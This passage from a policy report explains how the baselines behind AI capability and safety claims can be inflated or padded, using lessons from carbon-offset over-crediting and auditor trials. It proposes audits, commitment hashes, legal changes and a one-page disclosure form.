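Probst and colleagues describe a recalculation of 51 projects that found only 10.9% of the claimed cuts were likely to be real. A randomised trial in India shows one reason. Researchers gave efficient stoves to 96 of 187 households, but 40% of those 96 kept using their old stove too, and wood use did not differ significantly between the two groups. Asking people only whether they used the new stove would have missed their continued use of the old one, and people may also give the answer they think project staff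 want.

A claimed saving can be badly wrong even when no single assumption behind it is absurd, because the errors multiply. In a hypothetical stove project, the developer assumes that households use the stove 90% of the time, that 90% of the wood doesn't grow back and that full use saves two tonnes of wood a year. The true figures are 60%, 40% and one tonne. The developer therefore claims a yearly saving of 1.62 tonnes of non-renewable wood per household, while the real saving is 0.24 tonnes. The three assumptions are too high by factors of 1.5, 2.25 and 2, which makes the claim almost seven times the real saving.

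According to Probst and colleagues, methods that directly meter stove or fuel use carry the lowest risk of over-crediting. In the recalculation, most of the inputs had errors that favoured the developers. The exceptions included some standard emission factors, which were too low.

An AI claim relies on a default value when its baseline is assumed rather than measured. In its announcement about the ten Erdős problems, OpenAI treated the label "open" as evidence that nobody had solved them. Estimates of how long a task would take a person are another common default. If a developer assumes that a job takes an expert 40 hours at $200 an hour, when it really takes 15 hours and the normal rate is $100, the claimed saving is calculated from a baseline of $8,000 instead of $1,500.

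A sign of gaming is a baseline figure that no test run, participant or log supports. One such figure may be unavoidable. When a claim depends on several, a reader should check whether they all make the new model look better, since honest errors would sometimes make it look worse.

### Padding the baseline to make a model look ordinary

An AI company facing a safety decision may choose a baseline so strong that a dangerous model seems to add little. In the software example, the company could use the internet alone as the baseline in its launch announcement and report that the new model triples novices' success rate. If the task were dangerous, the company could use a competitor's restricted model as the baseline in its safety report and report a gain of five points. Both statements would be accurate, although most novices can't access the competitor's model.

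Meta's rule that a model must "uniquely" enable a threat could be gamed in this way. No public evidence shows that Meta has used this weakness to release a model it knew to be dangerous.

A company can also reach a reassuring result by testing its own model badly. It might leave refusals switched on in an open-weight model, give testers too little time or recruit too few people. Suppose a model doubles novices' success rate on a dangerous task from 20% to 40%. A trial with 20 people in each group would still find "no significant uplift" about 70% of the time, even if the company hadn't padded the baseline. Reflection's reassuring trial of Beam had only ten people per group and left refusals on, although the company disclosed the small sample.

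These errors may last longer than exaggerated advertising. A customer who pays for a new model and gets the old one's results can complain or leave, but people harmed because a safety report understated what a model adds may never learn that the report existed. In carbon markets, cheap credits suited buyers as well as sellers, which suggests that gaming persists when buyers don't suffer from it. Romm and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 of the largest corporate users of credits from 2020 to 2023, which found that 87% of their credits came from project types with a high risk of over-crediting.

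Outsiders can detect an inflated baseline by comparing a company's launch announcement with its safety report. It would be exposed if the same rival model scored 30% on a task in the announcement and 55% on the same task in the safety report, with no explanation for the difference. A similar comparison exposed the HFC-23 plants, which produced less waste when they earned nothing from it.

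## Auditing and reporting the claim

Outsiders can catch some gamed baselines by comparing a company's published documents. An auditor can also read the test logs, rerun the models and ask for results the company left out.

### What the auditor does

Suppose a company announces that its new model, Heron 2, is "the first AI that lets anyone repair software like an expert, tripling success rates". The company ran a three-arm trial with 380 people using Heron 2, 380 using the best public model and 40 using the internet alone. The results are the same as in the software example.

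The auditor starts by rewriting the claim so that it names the task, the actor, the comparison, the budget and the date. "Tripling" here means a rise from 20% with the internet alone to 60% with Heron 2. The company should agree to the new wording before the audit continues. Otherwise it could dispute an unwelcome verdict by saying it meant something else.

The auditor then checks that the company fixed its baseline before it saw any results. The best evidence is a plan, filed with an outside registry, that names the comparison models, scaffolds, budgets and pass mark. A date typed on an internal document proves little. If someone changed the plan later, as Active Site did with one pass mark, the auditor finds out what that person knew when they made the change.

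Repeating a trial with 800 people would cost too much, but the auditor can rerun the public model by itself on some of the same faults. The auditor picks the faults at random and has people outside the company set up the model. If the public model repaired 22 of 50 faults with the company's scaffold and 34 with the auditor's, the company probably understated the baseline. The auditor should also try the better scaffold on Heron 2, because tuning only the public model would bias the comparison in that model's favor. With a sample of 50, the auditor can detect a badly handled baseline but can't confirm a ten-point lead, because the margin of error is about 14 percentage points.

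An auditor checking the human comparison needs records of each participant's experience and tools, and the reason for any exclusion. A random sample of screen recordings can show whether people in the group without AI used it anyway. Exclusions made after the results came in deserve the most suspicion. If 210 of 400 people succeeded with the public model and the company then dropped 20 of the successful ones, the success rate would fall from 52.5% to 50%.

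Omitted comparisons are harder to find because the company's report doesn't mention them. Computing bills and server logs help because they cover unreported runs. If the logs show that the company tried the public model with four scaffolds and the report covers only one, the auditor asks for the other three results. The auditor also lists the public models available on the date of the claim and the benchmarks the company used for its last few models, and asks about any that are missing from the report.

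Finally, the auditor gives a confidence level for each part of the claim and lists what they accepted on the company's word. The auditor can be much more confident in Heron 2's 40-point gain over the internet alone than in its 10-point lead over the public model. Even if the company did everything right, an identical trial would have only about a 70% chance of finding a statistically significant lead over the public model again, because the true lead may be smaller than ten points. A failed repeat would therefore not prove that the company had cheated.

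### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Auditors have a reason to be lenient with a company that chooses and pays them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where highly polluting factories had to hire auditors to measure their emissions every year. As safeguards, the state already required auditors to renew their certificates every two years, limited them to auditing the same factory for three years in a row, and could revoke their certificates for false reports.

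These safeguards did not work. Factories paid about $480 on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about $800, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement.

For the two-year trial, the researchers randomly put about half of 473 factories under a new system. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund. Independent engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks, remeasuring the same pollutants for a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the researchers kept the average fee the same but paid the more accurate auditors more.

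Near the end of the trial, the colleges also checked factories that still chose their own auditors. The results for particulates, a form of air pollution, show how those auditors had been misreporting:

| Share of readings at 75–100% of the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Factories that chose their auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Factories with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

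Auditors chosen by the factories reported 7% of particulate readings as over the limit, while the back-checks found 59% over it. Across all pollutants, these auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits. The new system, which assigned auditors to factories, cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the factories that had not chosen them. The factories with assigned auditors also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest ones.

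The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Back-checks alone would be weak, for example, because auditors known to be lenient would still attract customers. According to 3ie, which supported the study, the results convinced Gujarat's regulator to begin changing its rules to make audits independent.

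Carbon markets have the same conflict of interest, because project developers choose and pay the validators who check their projects. Duflo and colleagues list carbon offsets among the markets with this arrangement, but their trial does not show how much validators contributed to over-crediting. Many over-credited projects followed the rules, so even an honest validator would have approved them. Independent auditors would help more where a registry assigns the baseline, or where the auditor may reject a baseline that the rules allow.

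For AI, a public body could keep a list of qualified auditors, remove any with a conflict of interest and assign one of the rest at random. Developers would pay into a common fund. New York's law already makes large developers share the running costs of the state's AI office, so a similar charge could pay for audits. The auditor's fee must cover the cost of rerunning models, because otherwise the auditor would lose money by testing and have a reason not to do it.

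A second team should then repeat a random fifth of the auditor's tests. If an auditor had falsified ten results, the second team would have an 89% chance of repeating at least one. These back-checks should work better for AI than for pollution, because a factory's emissions can change between visits but testers can rerun the same version of a model. The main difficulty is finding enough auditors. Few organisations can test frontier models well, and many of those already work with the developers, so a random draw might have only two or three candidates.

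### Evidence that a company can't publish

A company may have good reasons to keep evidence secret. Publishing an unpatched software flaw would help attackers, and publishing test questions would let later models train on them. A commitment hash lets the company prove later that it had a document without revealing it now.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown file from its string or to build a different file with the same string. The company publishes the string immediately and the file later, and anyone can then check that they match. If the file is short and predictable, such as a single test score, the company should add random text to it first. Otherwise outsiders could hash every possible score until one matched.

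Anthropic published hashes of files about flaws it had found with Claude Mythos Preview but could not yet describe publicly. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a hash proves nothing about a file's contents, and that the files "could be empty". Until Anthropic reveals a file, its hash shows only that the company had some file by the date the hash was published. Once the file is revealed, readers can see what Anthropic knew by that date.

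Anthropic (2026) listed 7,349 hashes on 2 November, each with a "date committed" taken from the company's own records. That date can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the hash or first listed it. The date a hash became public matters, and proving it requires an independent copy of the page, such as one in a web archive.

Even a revealed file does not show that the finding was new. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity examined an early version of the list and found several flaws that developers seemed to have fixed before Anthropic reported them. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but anyone can check the dates. Similarly, AISLE had found and fixed a flaw in the security library OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it. There are also more hashes than separate discoveries. Anthropic lowered three of its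 published totals in November after finding that many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates.

A hash also does not show that a flaw is real. Anthropic relies on six outside security firms to check this, and by November they had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% of them. This partly addresses the earlier criticism that Anthropic had not published a false-alarm rate. But the firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates, and Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to developers without this check.

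A hash can't prove that no public model could have found the same flaw. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists what each hashed document contains, including the exact version of the program, a description of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it. The list doesn't include the model that found the flaw, the number of attempts or any test of a public model. Some of the findings came from other Claude models, so a hash alone doesn't show that Mythos Preview found the flaw.

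An auditor could fill this gap before Anthropic reveals the files. Under a confidentiality agreement, the auditor would draw 50 findings at random and run the best public model on the program versions that contained those flaws, with the same budget and no hints. If the public model found 20 of the flaws, at least some of the claimed advance would already have been public. The test would understate the public model's ability, because it would not count flaws that only the public model would have found.

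A company can also hash its test plan, including its choice of baseline, before testing and reveal the plan with the results. It could cheat by hashing ten plans and revealing only the most flattering one, so it should publish every hash in one permanent list, where readers would notice the nine hashes whose plans were never revealed. Anthropic keeps such a list and never removes a hash, even when it withdraws a finding.

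Some evidence, such as a company's research records, may stay secret permanently. An outside reviewer can read it and publish a redacted report, as METR did in its assessment of Anthropic's pace of progress. Readers then have to trust the reviewer's judgement, which is easier if the reviewer states what they saw, who chose the redactions, and whether the published version gives a fair impression of the full report. The published version should almost always include the names and dates of the comparison models, the number of attempts and the success rates, because these rarely help an attacker.

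### What the law requires

Illinois is the only one of the three American states with frontier AI laws to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must be technically competent, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the results.

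The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, which was the main weakness of the old Gujarat system. An auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee is guaranteed. The law doesn't require anyone to repeat the auditor's checks.

The audit is also narrower than the procedure above. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer has met its obligations under the law and whether its internal controls are adequate. The auditor must see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, but has no duty to rerun a model. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

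California and New York rely on disclosure. California's law (as reproduced by AGORA) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (as published by the State Senate) both require large developers to publish a safety framework. When developers release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois requires similar summaries in a machine-readable format.

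The California, New York and Illinois laws don't require a company to state its baseline. All three have an exclusion for information available elsewhere, but it limits which risks count and doesn't require a company to name the models it used for comparison. A company could report "no significant uplift" without saying whether the control group had only the internet or also a rival's model.

Two other provisions could still make baselines matter. Developers must follow their own frameworks, so a company that writes a baseline into its framework has to use it. All three laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. An Illinois auditor could object under that rule if a company used a padded baseline to make a dangerous model look ordinary. The rule would not cover Heron 2's announcement, because it concerns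 ordinary software repair.

All three states let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe and justify what they remove, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The simplest improvement would be to require developers to state a baseline in the summaries they already have to publish.

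### A one-page form

The form below covers what a reader needs to judge a claim. The company fills in everything except the last two audit entries, and readers can ask about any empty field. Wren 5 is an invented name for the best public model.

| Field | Entry for Heron 2 |
|---|---|
| Task | Repair one fault in an unfamiliar program so that it passes hidden tests |
| Actor | Adults with a technical degree who have never worked as programmers |
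| Baselines | Internet without AI; Wren 5, the best of five public models in a pilot test |
| Dates | Plan registered 26 October 2026; trial 2–27 November; list of public models rechecked 1 December |
| Budget per person | One working day and one submission |
| Average cost per attempt, with wages | Internet $280; Wren 5 $300; Heron 2 $420 |
| Elicitation | 40 hours of set-up for each model, by people who knew it well |
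| Success rates (95% intervals) | Internet 20% (10–35%); Wren 5 50% (45–55%); Heron 2 60% (55–65%) |
| Lead over best public model | 10 points (3 to 17) |
| Gain over no AI | 40 points (27 to 53) |
| Omitted comparisons | People using both models; specialists using Heron 2; rivals' restricted models |
| Withheld evidence | The test faults, to keep them out of training data; hash published 26 October |
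| Expiry | 1 March 2027, or the release of a better public model if that comes first |
| Auditor | Assigned at random and paid by a public body |
| Auditor's rerun | Wren 5 alone repaired 23 of 50 faults with the company's scaffold and 25 with the auditor's |
| Auditor's confidence | 99% that Heron 2 helps these novices more than the internet alone; 85% that it helps them more than Wren 5 |

The company's original claim was:

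> Heron 2 is the first AI that lets anyone repair software like an expert, tripling success rates.

With the form filled in, it could write:

> In a November 2026 trial, novices with technical degrees repaired 60% of unfamiliar software faults using Heron 2, compared with 50% using the best public model and 20% using the internet alone. Each person had one working day and one submission. Heron 2's lead over the public model was 10 percentage points (95% interval 3 to 17). This claim expires on 1 March 2027, or when a better public model comes out.

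The new version drops "first" because novices could already repair half the faults with Wren 5. It drops "anyone" because every participant had a technical degree, and "like an expert" because specialists succeed 70% of the time with the internet alone. "Tripling" is accurate for the comparison with no AI, and the company could have kept it alongside the result for Wren 5. If the company also advertised Heron 2 as cheaper, it would have to say "cheaper than a specialist", because a successful repair costs less with Wren 5.
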